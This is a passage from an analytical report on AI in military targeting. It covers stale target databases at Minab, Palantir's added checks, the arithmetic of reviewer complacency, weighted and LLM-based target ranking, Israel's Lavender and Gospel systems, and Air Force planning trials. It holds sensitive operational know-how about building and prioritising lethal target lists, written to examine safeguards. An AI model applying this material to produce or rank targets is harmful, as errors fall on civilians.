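The problem could get worse if someone enters the new file in the database as a review. The record's age warning may then disappear, although nobody has learned anything new about the site. Another model may later cite the file as a recent source that confirms the old entry, even though both rely on the same picture from 2014. To prevent this, the software could keep an entry's date unchanged unless someone attaches newer evidence, and could show the date of the latest evidence beside each claim about the building's use.

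The same model can do the opposite job and look for reasons not to strike. At Minab, four kinds of search would have had something to find:

| Check | Question | What existed before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Age | How old is the latest evidence of the building's use? | Warnings in both databases that the information needed an update |
| Contradiction | Does any other record disagree with the entry? | The analyst's note from 2019 |
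| Recent imagery | What has changed since the picture in the file? | A fence, a separate entrance, a pitch, and children in the yard |
| Public sources | What do maps and listings show at this location? | An entry for the school in Iranian business listings |

Reuters found the business listing, according to Albergotti. The table benefits from hindsight, and a search through a thousand files would also turn up many meaningless contradictions. Still, each of these clues was available before the strike, and finding the last two required no secret source.

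Some rows are better suited to other tools. Simple software can compare dates, and computer vision can compare images. A language model is most useful for notes and listings, because it can recognise that a remark such as "the yard is now marked for games" conflicts with a code for naval facilities, and it can search in Persian for an analyst who doesn't read the language. It can also run the other tools and gather their results. But it could have found the 2019 note only if someone had given it access to the tool where the analyst wrote the note. Connecting the databases might have helped more at Minab than any model.

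According to Albergotti's sources, people review the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they commonly ask for computer vision to compare old and new images. The software therefore usually makes the comparison only after a person has noticed something. For fixed sites, it would make more sense to run the comparison on every target and have people examine the differences.

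The wording of a question steers the search, so the model should start from the coordinates, without the file's description, and look for what stands there and who has used it in the past year. The analyst should get the results alongside the file to see any disagreement between them.

Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. The idea is sensible and inexpensive, but it has practical limits. Classified networks have little or no connection to the internet, so staff would need to copy public maps onto them and keep the copies current. Searching for a site online could also reveal the military's interest in it. Many small clinics and schools do not appear on public maps, and an enemy could create a false listing to protect a depot. A civilian listing should therefore lead to a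 closer look, but a missing listing should not count as evidence that a building is military.

### The checks that Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. They look for "factors that would disqualify a target" and for inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed, according to the company's statement to Bloomberg, which Erfan quotes. Some of Central Command's staff had thought the software already did something close to this. Palantir now offers to help find the deficiencies that it said were not its responsibility, though adding a safeguard after an accident is not an admission of having caused it.

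The company's description omits how well the functions work. To judge that, a buyer would need to know how many bad files they flag, how many sound files they flag by mistake, and which databases they can search. Database access may matter most. The AI that checked financial briefs, for example, caught planted errors only when it could consult the original statements. A function that can read only the target file and the database behind it is in a similar position to the reviewers in the Belgrade case.

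Palantir has a commercial reason to stress these functions. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's new focus on protecting civilians to its position in a divided Washington. The record of earlier promises is also discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars and The Intercept of early US experiments with military AI in Somalia, found more civilian harm after the AI was introduced and no evidence that it reduced harm. The increase could have other causes, such as a change in the number or kind of strikes, and the study predates the new checks. It is a reason to ask Palantir for measurements, but weak evidence of what they would show.

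The Pentagon could get these measurements without waiting for another mistake by collecting old records of sites that later became schools, clinics or housing, mixing them with records of sites that are still military, and running the checker on all of them. The sample must be large, because a checker that found all of 20 converted sites might still miss as many as 14% of such sites in general. If it found all of 100, it might still miss up to about 3%. The test should include places with poor public maps, because a checker that does well on European suburbs might do badly on a small town in southern Iran.

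### When a clean result makes things worse

A checker that finds real errors can still leave more errors in the files than reviewers would leave working alone. Suppose that 10 files in a batch of 1,000 are wrong and that reviewers working alone catch 6. With a checker, they correct 90% of the wrong files it flags, because they know where to look. The number of errors left then depends on how carefully they read the files it does not flag.

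| Situation | Wrong files flagged | Share caught among unflagged wrong files | Wrong files left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | None | 60% | 4.0 |
| Checker finds half; reviewers stay careful | 5 | 60% | 2.5 |
| Checker finds half; reviewers relax | 5 | 10% | 5.0 |
| Checker finds 80%; reviewers relax | 8 | 10% | 2.6 |

In the third row, the checker has found five real errors, and the staff would probably praise it, but more wrong files remain than before the office used it. That checker breaks even when reviewers catch 30% of the errors in unflagged files. If they catch less, the office would be better off without it. The last row shows that a good enough checker helps even when people become careless. The office can't know which row applies to it unless it measures the catch rate.

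The calculation is also a little optimistic because it assumes that reviewers find the errors the checker misses as easily as any others. Some of those errors will be in files where all the records agree but are wrong, and people will also find these hard to catch.

False alarms can also lead reviewers to dismiss real warnings. If the checker flags 5% of the 990 files without errors, reviewers face about 50 false alarms along with the five real ones, so only about one flag in eleven points to an error. Reviewers who have cleared twenty flagged files in a row will be tempted to clear the next without opening it. Warnings that information is old are especially easy to dismiss, because they may appear on much of the target list if the database has been neglected. A commander in a hurry can then ignore them and approve all the targets together, including the one where the warning matters.

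Part of the remedy is for the software to list the sources it searched, the date of the newest image it compared, and the sources it could not reach. "No problems found" is a bad message because it could follow either a thorough search or a failed one. For the embassy in Belgrade, the report might have read, "No protected site found in three databases; no recent list of diplomatic addresses available." An officer might still have approved the target, but would have known that the diplomatic addresses needed checking.

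The system could also make a warning harder to bypass by blocking any target with an expired entry until someone adds dated evidence of its present use, or until a named officer overrides the block for that target alone and records why. Suppose 400 targets on a list of 1,000 have expired entries and each takes half an hour to recheck. The work would take 200 hours, or ten hours each for 20 analysts. In a war that begins with weeks of planning, there is time for this. There may not be time to recheck a missile launcher that has just left its shelter, which is a good reason to apply the block to fixed sites first.

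A language model can draft most of a target file if each claim links to a dated record, because a person can then open the records and judge the file. The model can also search for facts that would disqualify the target, if it has sources beyond the original entry and reviewers keep reading a sample of the files it passes. The analysts and the board should decide whether the remaining evidence is good enough to call a building military. They should not count the model's failure to find disqualifying facts as a reason to do so unless they know what it searched.

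## Setting priorities, nominating targets and ranking them

A force rarely has enough aircraft, missiles and hours to strike every valid target at once, so staff rank the targets and work down the list. The ranking should follow from what the commander wants to achieve. Suppose the objective is to stop drone attacks on a port. Staff cannot tell from this alone whether to strike the launch site or the workshop that makes the engines, so the commander adds that the attacks must fall sharply before a supply convoy arrives in ten days. Staff then turn this guidance into criteria they can apply to every target, such as how soon a strike would reduce the attacks, how long the effect would last, and how good the intelligence is.

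One simple method is to score each target from 0 to 10 on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight and add up the results. The invented table below compares the cold store with three other targets. The last three columns give the totals under different weights, in the order quick effect, lasting effect, intelligence.

| Target | Quick effect | Lasting effect | Intelligence | Speed matters most (50/20/30) | Lasting effect matters most (20/60/20) | Intelligence matters most (20/20/60) |
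|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch site | 9 | 2 | 7 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Radio relay | 7 | 3 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Cold store | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Engine workshop | 2 | 9 | 6 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 5.8 |

The facts are the same in every column. If speed matters most, the launch site comes first and the workshop last. If lasting effect matters most, the order is reversed, and a force with aircraft for only two strikes would hit two completely different targets. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which targets are hit. That person may be a staff officer who reused the weights from the last operation's spreadsheet, while the commander who signs the list sees only the order.

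Weighted totals also let a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another. If the intelligence on the workshop were poor enough to score 1 instead of 6, the workshop would still come first in the middle ranking, with a total of 6.0. A staff can prevent this by setting a minimum standard of evidence before it scores anything. A target has to be lawful to enter the list, because no amount of military usefulness can make up for being unlawful.

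### Asking a language model for the order

In March 2026, a US defence official told MIT Technology Review that staff could give a generative AI model a list of possible targets and ask it to prioritise them. People would then check the results, but the account did not specify what they would check them against, how long they would have, or whether they would read the files of targets ranked near the bottom. Reports differ on whether Claude ranked targets in this way during the Iran war.

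Checking a ranking is harder than checking a summary because no original document contains the right order. A reviewer can rank the targets independently and compare the two lists, but that takes as long as doing the job without the model. Reading the model's list to see whether it looks sensible takes only a minute, but it is a weak check because most orderings of plausible targets look sensible.

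A written scoring rule is much easier to question than a language model's ranking. In the example, if intelligence keeps a weight of 20%, the launch site ranks above the workshop once quick effect gets more than about 39%. The commander and staff can argue about whether quick effect deserves that much weight. A language model's ranking depends on billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can point to the one that represents quick effect. If an officer asks for the weights, the model will give some, but they may have played no part in producing the list. The officer can at least check whether the stated weights would produce the same order.

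Irrelevant details can also change a model's preferences. Wang and colleagues (*Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*, 2023) asked ChatGPT to judge which of two chatbots had answered a question better. They could make the weaker chatbot win on 66 of 80 questions by changing only the order of the answers. That model is long out of date, and judging answers is a different task from ranking targets, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a current model would do this, but it is a good reason to test for the problem.

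A staff can easily test whether a model's ranking is stable by submitting the same 40 targets twenty times in shuffled order and seeing how far each one moves. If a cold store, for example, lands anywhere between 5th and 30th, its position on any one list is mostly noise. A stable ranking could still be wrong. A model might consistently rank targets with long files higher, when these are often the ones that analysts have watched for years rather than the ones that matter now.

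The wording of a request to a language model can change the question it answers. Requests for the "most urgent", "most important" and "most dangerous" targets should produce different lists. An officer who types one of these terms instead of another changes the weights given to the ranking criteria, possibly without noticing, and the commander may never see the request.

It is safer for the model to fill in the scores and quote the passage behind each one, while people set the weights and ordinary software calculates the totals. The analyst can then open the passage and dispute a single score. Small errors can still change the ranking when totals are close. In the first ranking, raising the radio relay's score for quick effect from 7 to 8 would lift its total from 6.8 to 7.3, ahead of the launch site, so the list should show near-ties as ties.

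### Israel's target machines

The most detailed public accounts of software that nominates targets concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Lavender rated people, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed mainly buildings. The accounts describe machine learning applied to surveillance data and do not identify either system as a language model.

Israel wanted more targets before it had these tools. In earlier wars, its air force ran out of targets after a few weeks because it had hit everything it knew about, according to RUSI. In response, the military set up a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts to build a bank of targets in advance. In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government, said 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. Aviv Kochavi, a former head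 of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), said the new machine produced 100 a day in May 2021, and that the military attacked half of them.

The Gospel combines data from many sources and suggests objects that may have a military use. Human Rights Watch (2024), citing press reports, says these include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that Israel attacked to shock the population. The software searches for homes and power targets because someone decided, when setting guidance, that they were worth finding. Sources told +972 Magazine in 2023 that such systems let the army strike homes on a massive scale, even where the only Hamas member was a junior one.

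In *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war describe Lavender as a program that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Human Rights Watch found technical details in a 2023 lecture by a Unit 8200 officer about a tool that it believes is Lavender or shares its technology. Engineers give the tool data on known members of armed groups and on a much larger population whose status is unknown. The tool learns what the known members have in common and rates everyone else by how closely they resemble those members.

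Resemblance is a weak basis for the score if many civilians share the traits. A 2021 book by the unit's commander suggested clues such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones and addresses. Lavender may not have used these clues. If it did, the war would have made them much less useful, because Israel ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes, and people lost their phones or gave them to relatives.

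The definition of a militant caused errors too. A source who worked with Lavender's developers told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The program could therefore mark people as likely targets because they communicated like rescue workers. Officers said it also flagged police, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a militant's former phone.

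### The 10% and the 20 seconds

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that it had correctly linked 90% of them to Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. At its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of them would not have been militants.

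The true number could be higher or lower, and the sample is poor evidence about any list made later. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, and that the program then marked more police and civil defence staff. Suppose that 10,000 people score above the first threshold, 1,000 of them wrongly marked, and that lowering it adds 5,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly marked. The error rate for the whole list doubles to 20%, and among the people added it is 40%. A staff that still quoted the original 10% would understate the error rate among the people it was now deciding to attack by a factor of four.

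The sample also measured links to Hamas, which runs ministries and employs civilians as well as fighters. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a police officer as correctly identified.

The sources said officers spent about 20 seconds on each alleged junior militant, mainly checking that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check can reveal that a militant has passed his phone to his wife, but not that he has passed it to his brother, and it doesn't protect a male rescue worker who has been misidentified. The catch rate in the earlier error calculation would therefore stay low however carefully officers did the check.

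At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each it takes 18,500 hours, or a little over nine days for 200 analysts working ten hours a day. A four-hour investigation of each person would take the same analysts 74 days. An army with hundreds of targeting staff could have done the half-hour check, but only by striking more slowly. One officer defended the quick method to Abraham, saying that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant and that the army accepts the errors.

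B. gave a different defence, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Anger does distort judgment, but a program keeps it out of only the scoring. People under the same strain still chose the threshold and, in B.'s account, shouted for more targets when the list ran out.

### What the IDF denies

The IDF rejects this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence and does not list confirmed militants who may be attacked. It also said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. According to a longer explanation from the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, an analyst must independently examine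 any suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike after an individual assessment. The IDF says that neither tool can be the sole basis for identifying a target.

Some of the claims made by the IDF and by Abraham's sources can both be true. The IDF denies that software selects targets autonomously, and the sources said that people approved the strikes, though after almost no checking. A written rule can also require an independent examination even if officers ignore it in the first weeks of a war. However, the two sides contradict each other on whether the army authorised officers to rely on Lavender's output.

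The denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture, in which a serving officer described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and setting a threshold. The officer also stressed that people make the final decisions. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the IDF also does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

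The evidence that Israel had such a scoring tool is therefore strong. The evidence on how people used it is weaker, because it rests on anonymous officers and nobody outside the military has examined the records. Kahn and colleagues' doubts about the quick reviews thus remain unresolved. In a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said the New York Times had confirmed part of his reporting, but he meant the number of civilian deaths the army allowed, not the 20-second reviews.

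The IDF also told the Washington Post that its tools had reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate, according to The Jerusalem Post. That could be true of a tool that is used carefully. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions, but found no indication of a process for correcting the model during operations. Comparing error rates for targets that analysts built with and without the tools would help test the IDF's claim.

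Lavender's 10% error rate cannot be applied to a language model, which works differently and would make different mistakes. The organisational problems would remain. A staff using a language model has no numerical threshold to lower, but it can ask for "possible" instead of "probable" members and get a longer list. The model would also give a paragraph of reasons for each name, which an officer with 20 seconds to check it might find more convincing than a score of 83.

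### Does a list only put work in order?

Defenders of these tools say that a list only tells people what to look at first. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the Iran war, saying that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The Pentagon makes a similar promise about Agent Network, whose AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets.

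This defence works if people check everything on the list and have the time and weapons to reach the end, because the order then affects only the timing. If a program ranks 1,000 targets and the staff can examine only 50, it has in practice rejected the other 950 without anyone considering why. Any option that Agent Network doesn't display is rejected in the same way.

Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that AI companies' red lines against fully autonomous weapons divert attention from the tools that already help select and prioritise targets. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not ensure control. But a program that searches 20,000 sites may find a missile store that no analyst had time to consider. As with unread reports,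 staff can sample the low-ranked targets at random to see what they are missing, and some analysts can nominate targets before they see the machine's list.

A fast supply of targets also changes what commanders ask for, which is harder to guard against. A day without new targets was normal when 20 officers needed most of a year to find 50, but it looks like a failure by the staff when a machine can produce 100 a day. One of Abraham's sources explained in the podcast how an emphasis on numbers then changes the kind of target. An army that wants tens of thousands of targets ends up bombing houses, because Gaza had perhaps a few hundred rocket launchers, weapons stores and similar sites to find, but if Hamas had 40,000 militants, each had a home.

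The demand for more targets predates the software. The Israeli air force was running out of targets years earlier and built the directorate for that reason. The software's speed lets staff meet the demand by lowering the standard of evidence, which takes seconds and may leave no trace in the target's file. One remedy is to make the evidence threshold part of the commander's guidance. The commander would set it before the campaign and would have to sign any change, and a fresh sample would be checked at the new level. The staff should also be able to report that it has no good targets left.

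### Nominating people and nominating objects

A wrong nomination is harder to disprove for a person than for a building, and the person has no chance to object. An analyst who doubts that a building is a depot can check new images, which may show lorries or children in a yard, and the building will still be there next week. Membership of an armed group is not visible, so analysts infer it from contacts, messages and movements, evidence that also fits a member's relatives, neighbours and colleagues.

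The distinction is less clear when a force attacks homes. A house becomes a target because of who lives there, so the nomination depends on the claims that this person is a militant and that he is inside. If each claim is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time. Abraham's sources said that the army sometimes bombed a house when the intended target was not there, because officers had not verified his location in real time. Human Rights Watch says that phone tracking is not accurate enough to establish that a particular person is in a particular place.

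Language models can now do some of the work of finding people. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models read simulated social media posts from invented protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. In 200 tasks, they had to match accounts belonging to the same person and sort people into targets of interest, close associates and bystanders. Claude Mythos Preview did best. It took about 11 minutes on a typical 37,000-word sample, which an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. The posts were synthetic and somewhat unnatural, so Anthropic treats the results as a comparison between models, not a measure of real-world performance.

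F1, the measure that Anthropic used, also doesn't separate wrongly flagging people from missing real targets, the distinction that matters most here. It combines precision, the share of flagged people who are really targets, with recall, the share of real targets who get flagged. A model with 90% precision and 70% recall has an F1 of about 0.79, and so does a model with 70% precision and 90% recall. One in ten of the people flagged by the first model is not a target, compared with three in ten for the second. The second may still be the better tool for an investigator listing people to interview. A staff listing people to kill would need to know the precision separately, and in particular how often the model mistakes an associate for a target, since relatives and contacts were among the people Lavender reportedly misidentified.

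A language model can reasonably propose objects as targets if people set the criteria and each proposal comes with dated evidence that an analyst can check. When the potential target is a person, a resemblance to known militants can be a reason to start an investigation, which is roughly how the IDF says its analysts use Lavender. The investigation then has to find evidence of what that person does, from sources other than the pattern that produced the name. If the staff doesn't have time for that, the name should stay off the list.

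## Matching weapons to targets and drafting strike plans

Planners turn the ranked list into missions. For each target, they work out what damage the commander wants, which weapons could cause it, which units could deliver them in time and what support those units would need. This work runs from phase 3 of the joint targeting cycle into phase 5.

US doctrine allows a notional 72 hours for aircraft, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe each stage. Staff close the priority list 36 hours before the day of the strikes. Between 48 and 18 hours before that day, planners choose weapons and assign aircraft, crews and tankers. They then spend about six hours writing the air tasking order, which gives each flight its task, timings, call sign and radio frequencies.

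Choosing a weapon and planning its delivery take experience, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software could do either reliably. Assigning aircraft across all the missions is more like scheduling parcel deliveries, which companies such as FedEx and UPS already do with software. Scheduling software would help most with late changes. If the commander adds a target after the list has closed, planners must take aircraft from another mission, which then needs replacements from a third. People can rarely work through these changes by hand in time, but a scheduling program could do it in minutes.

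All of this scheduling can be done without a language model. A model is more useful for reading the commander's guidance, passing the right figures to the scheduling program, and drafting and comparing courses of action.

### Calculating an answer and estimating one

Suppose an officer asks how long an aircraft would take to reach the cold store. The distance is 420 kilometres and the aircraft flies at 700 kilometres an hour, so the flight takes 36 minutes. A language model without tools produces "36 minutes" the way it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next. The answer may well be right, but the officer has to redo the calculation to be sure. A model connected to a flight-planning program passes the distance and speed to that program, which does the calculation. Engineers can test the program beforehand against thousands of known answers, and a log can record its inputs and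 outputs.

The program cannot detect wrong inputs. If the 420 was in nautical miles, the flight takes 67 minutes, but the program will still return 36. The officer now has two figures to check, which is much easier than checking a paragraph.

Small errors add up in a long plan. If a plan needs 200 calculations and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all 200 are right is about 82%, assuming the errors are independent. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on adding pairs of long numbers. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, and most models made errors by the time the numbers had 20 digits. The one exception usually wrote a short program to do the sum. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), models answered 38% of questions correctly on one arithmetic test when they reasoned in text, and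 95% when a computer ran code they had written.

The strongest models gain less from a calculator. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found that running code improved accuracy only modestly, though it reduced errors such as dropped minus signs. The better reason to give these models a calculator is that someone can check its work.

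Code that a model writes on the spot is also less trustworthy than a tested calculator. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) cites research in which purpose-built medical calculators were more accurate than general code. It also reports that when models chose the wrong calculator, they had usually misunderstood the case. Missing data can cause similar trouble in air planning. In an example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, software finds two suitable aircraft and two available pilots but can't determine whether the pilots are qualified to use the weapon, because only their squadron holds that record.

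A plan can also work and still be wasteful. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, asked seven models for the shortest solutions to sliding-tile puzzles, with no tools and every move given in one reply. The three best, Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, solved every puzzle, but only 10% to 27% of their solutions to the main set were the shortest possible. On a separate set of puzzles that needed 50 or 60 moves, they used on average 71 to 99 more moves than necessary. A human planner who checked only whether an air campaign plan reached its goal would miss this kind of waste, which could mean extra fuel and more time in danger.

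Asking the model to check its own plan may not help. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) cites studies in which a model's criticism of its own plans could make the plans worse, while a reliable external checker improved them. Fuel limits and airspace conflicts are good candidates for external checking because questions about them have definite answers.

### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week trial, companies and Air Force programmers build tools in Las Vegas, and military staff try them in simulated battles with unclassified data. The published accounts do not make clear which tools use language models, so the results cannot be attributed to language models specifically.

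In the first trial, US and Canadian staff went through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice.

The second trial covered only the choice of which available weapon system would best destroy an identified target. Its main results come from the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In the third trial, which Henley describes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), the tools drafted whole courses of action, such as launching a long-range strike or moving aircraft to another base. A trial in May 2026 linked three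 tools that identified possible targets, matched them with forces and generated plans, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

| Trial | People alone | With AI, or AI alone | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Baseline run | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors on a par with human errors |
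| July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Errors on a par with people's; one tool about 70% valid |
| September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |
| May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes, by one captain's account | Five or six tasks in the same time | Analysis still under way when reported |

The reported speed advantage in July 2025 depends on the measure. The AI tools produced ten plans in eight seconds, while the human team produced three in 16 minutes. That makes the tools 120 times faster in total time, or 400 times faster per plan, which is the figure Breaking Defense gave. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). The eight seconds also exclude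 the time needed to check the plans. If an officer spends two minutes on each of the ten, checking alone takes 20 minutes, longer than the human team took to write its three.

Checking mattered because some of the July plans would not have worked. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the tools had proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. A general on the programme described such errors as subtle and said that two weeks was too short to build in all the checks. One change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of one company's recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. This is encouraging because a fixed rule, once written, can catch a mismatch between weapon and weather every time.

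The 70% in July and the 97% in September come from different tasks, so the rise should not be read as two months of progress. The 97% is also the result for the best tool in the trial, while the 48% is for the people's plans overall. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several more reasons for the gap between them. Staff trained mainly in air operations had an hour for problems that also involved space, cyber and naval forces. They worked under deliberate stress, and some forgot or misremembered parts of the 20 or so pages they had read beforehand. The company behind the best tool had reorganised all the spreadsheets and reworded the written guidance so that its software could use them.

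The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so the organisers added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could therefore score 97% without showing that it had stopped making the mistake reported in July. The published accounts do not explain how the judges defined "viable" or whether they knew which plans came from a machine.

Despite these reservations, the September result is the strongest evidence for the tools. Staffs in a real war will also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and more than half of the plans these people wrote failed. But Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

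Linking tools, as in the May 2026 trial, lets errors pass from one tool to the next. Reviewers may miss an error in the first tool's output, because a plan to strike a wrongly identified building can still be feasible.

### The option that isn't on the list

The staff in these trials valued the tools partly for showing them more options. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that an RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft came to mind first when something needed investigating, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Supporters can fairly argue that planners already narrow their options by starting from the equipment they know. Henley quotes Ohlund's view that machines can explore many plans and so keep options open as a battle develops.

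However, more plans do not necessarily give a commander more choice. In July 2025, two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. Nobody can compare 300 plans during a battle, so officers look at the top of the ranking. If the top ten plans differ only in which aircraft carry out the same strike, the commander effectively has one option.

The missing option is often to wait, and an early experiment shows how a system's design can exclude it. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to plan a battle in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The force had to cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. Each version of the system wrote five plans, and the researchers simulated each plan ten times. The best version, which included human corrections, scored 3.4% less on average than a human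 expert. It also lost more of its own units, perhaps because it gave orders only once, at the start, while the expert could change them throughout.

The model had to order every unit either to advance and fight whatever it met or to attack a particular enemy unit. Plans earned points for crossing bridges and destroying enemies, and lost points for casualties and for retreating across a bridge. These rules are reasonable for a game but would be bad for a targeting office, because the model could not order a unit to wait and a force that stayed where it was would have earned few points.

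A request can just as easily exclude the option of waiting. On the night when two buses stood outside the cold store, a tool built to find the best weapon for a target could have offered ten ways to destroy the building. The officer postponed the strike, which would not have been among those options. Ordinary software could solve this simply by adding "wait" and "do not strike" to every list, whatever the model proposes. Planners would then have to state the drawbacks of each, such as another night of drone assembly, and what the staff might learn in the meantime.

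### Critics, enthusiasts and the people who check the plans

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, wants armies to use AI for speed but warns against treating war as a calculation. In Vietnam, the US military measured progress by counting enemy dead, and units exaggerated their counts to please superiors. The counts were also a poor measure of the enemy's will to fight. A planning tool could repeat this mistake by favouring plans that score well, even when the score is a poor measure of progress. Gallitelli also draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who stressed that an enemy reacts in ways nobody can predict with certainty. COA-GPT's game captured little of this, because the enemy mostly held fixed positions.

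Planners could test a strike plan by having a language model play the enemy. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) cites simulated crises in which language models responded to an adversary and assessed the risk of escalation. Such a test could expose a plan that works only if the enemy does nothing. But the simulated enemy's behavior is still a guess, and repeated runs may all share the same error, so a plan that succeeds in many simulations could still fail against the real enemy.

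The instructions for COA-GPT contain four standards that help to divide the work between people and machines. A plan should be feasible with the time, space and resources available, suitable for the objective, clearly different from the other plans, and acceptable, meaning that its advantages justify its costs and risks. Software can check most of what makes a plan feasible. A language model can argue that a plan is suitable and compare it with the others, and a planner can test those arguments against the commander's guidance. The commander has to decide whether a plan is acceptable, because that depends on how much weight to give each advantage, cost and risk. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military doctrine, supports this division. Models were better at identifying facts in a scenario than at weighing competing values, and some invented rules when asked to justify an action.

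The person checking a finished plan still needs the skill to write one. The sergeant who welcomed unfamiliar options also admitted lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. A tool's most valuable suggestions may therefore be the ones its user is least able to criticise, so the office needs a reviewer who understands satellites when an option involves them. In conference remarks reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-network programmes, recommended starting with narrow uses, because operators then have a good sense of what the results should look like.

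Planners also learn by drafting. Someone who has had to move a tanker because two missions needed it at once will look for that problem in a machine's plan. Regular practice without the tool would help keep that skill. In live work, a planner could take five minutes before opening the machine's list to sketch one option, noting whether to strike at all, roughly how, and what would justify waiting.

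This takes time, which the tools can free up. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that automation could cut the time needed to allocate aircraft from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including review. They also warn that commanders may respond by cutting the time and staff for judgment. If planners keep some of the saved time, a language model can draft and compare the plans, while tested software does the calculations and people who know the forces involved review the result. If the saved time is used to strike more targets, planners will have more plans to review and less time than before to review them.

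## Estimating civilian harm and reviewing legality

Once planners have chosen a weapon, analysts can estimate how far its blast and fragments will reach and how many civilians the attack may kill or injure. A military lawyer reviews the strike, and the commander weighs the expected civilian harm against what the strike should achieve. Ordinary software already does the arithmetic for these estimates, while language models can read what people have written about a building and draft text that resembles a legal opinion.

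### How the forecast works

The most detailed public account of the American method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a July 2024 edition that only people with military or government network access can open, so some details may have changed.

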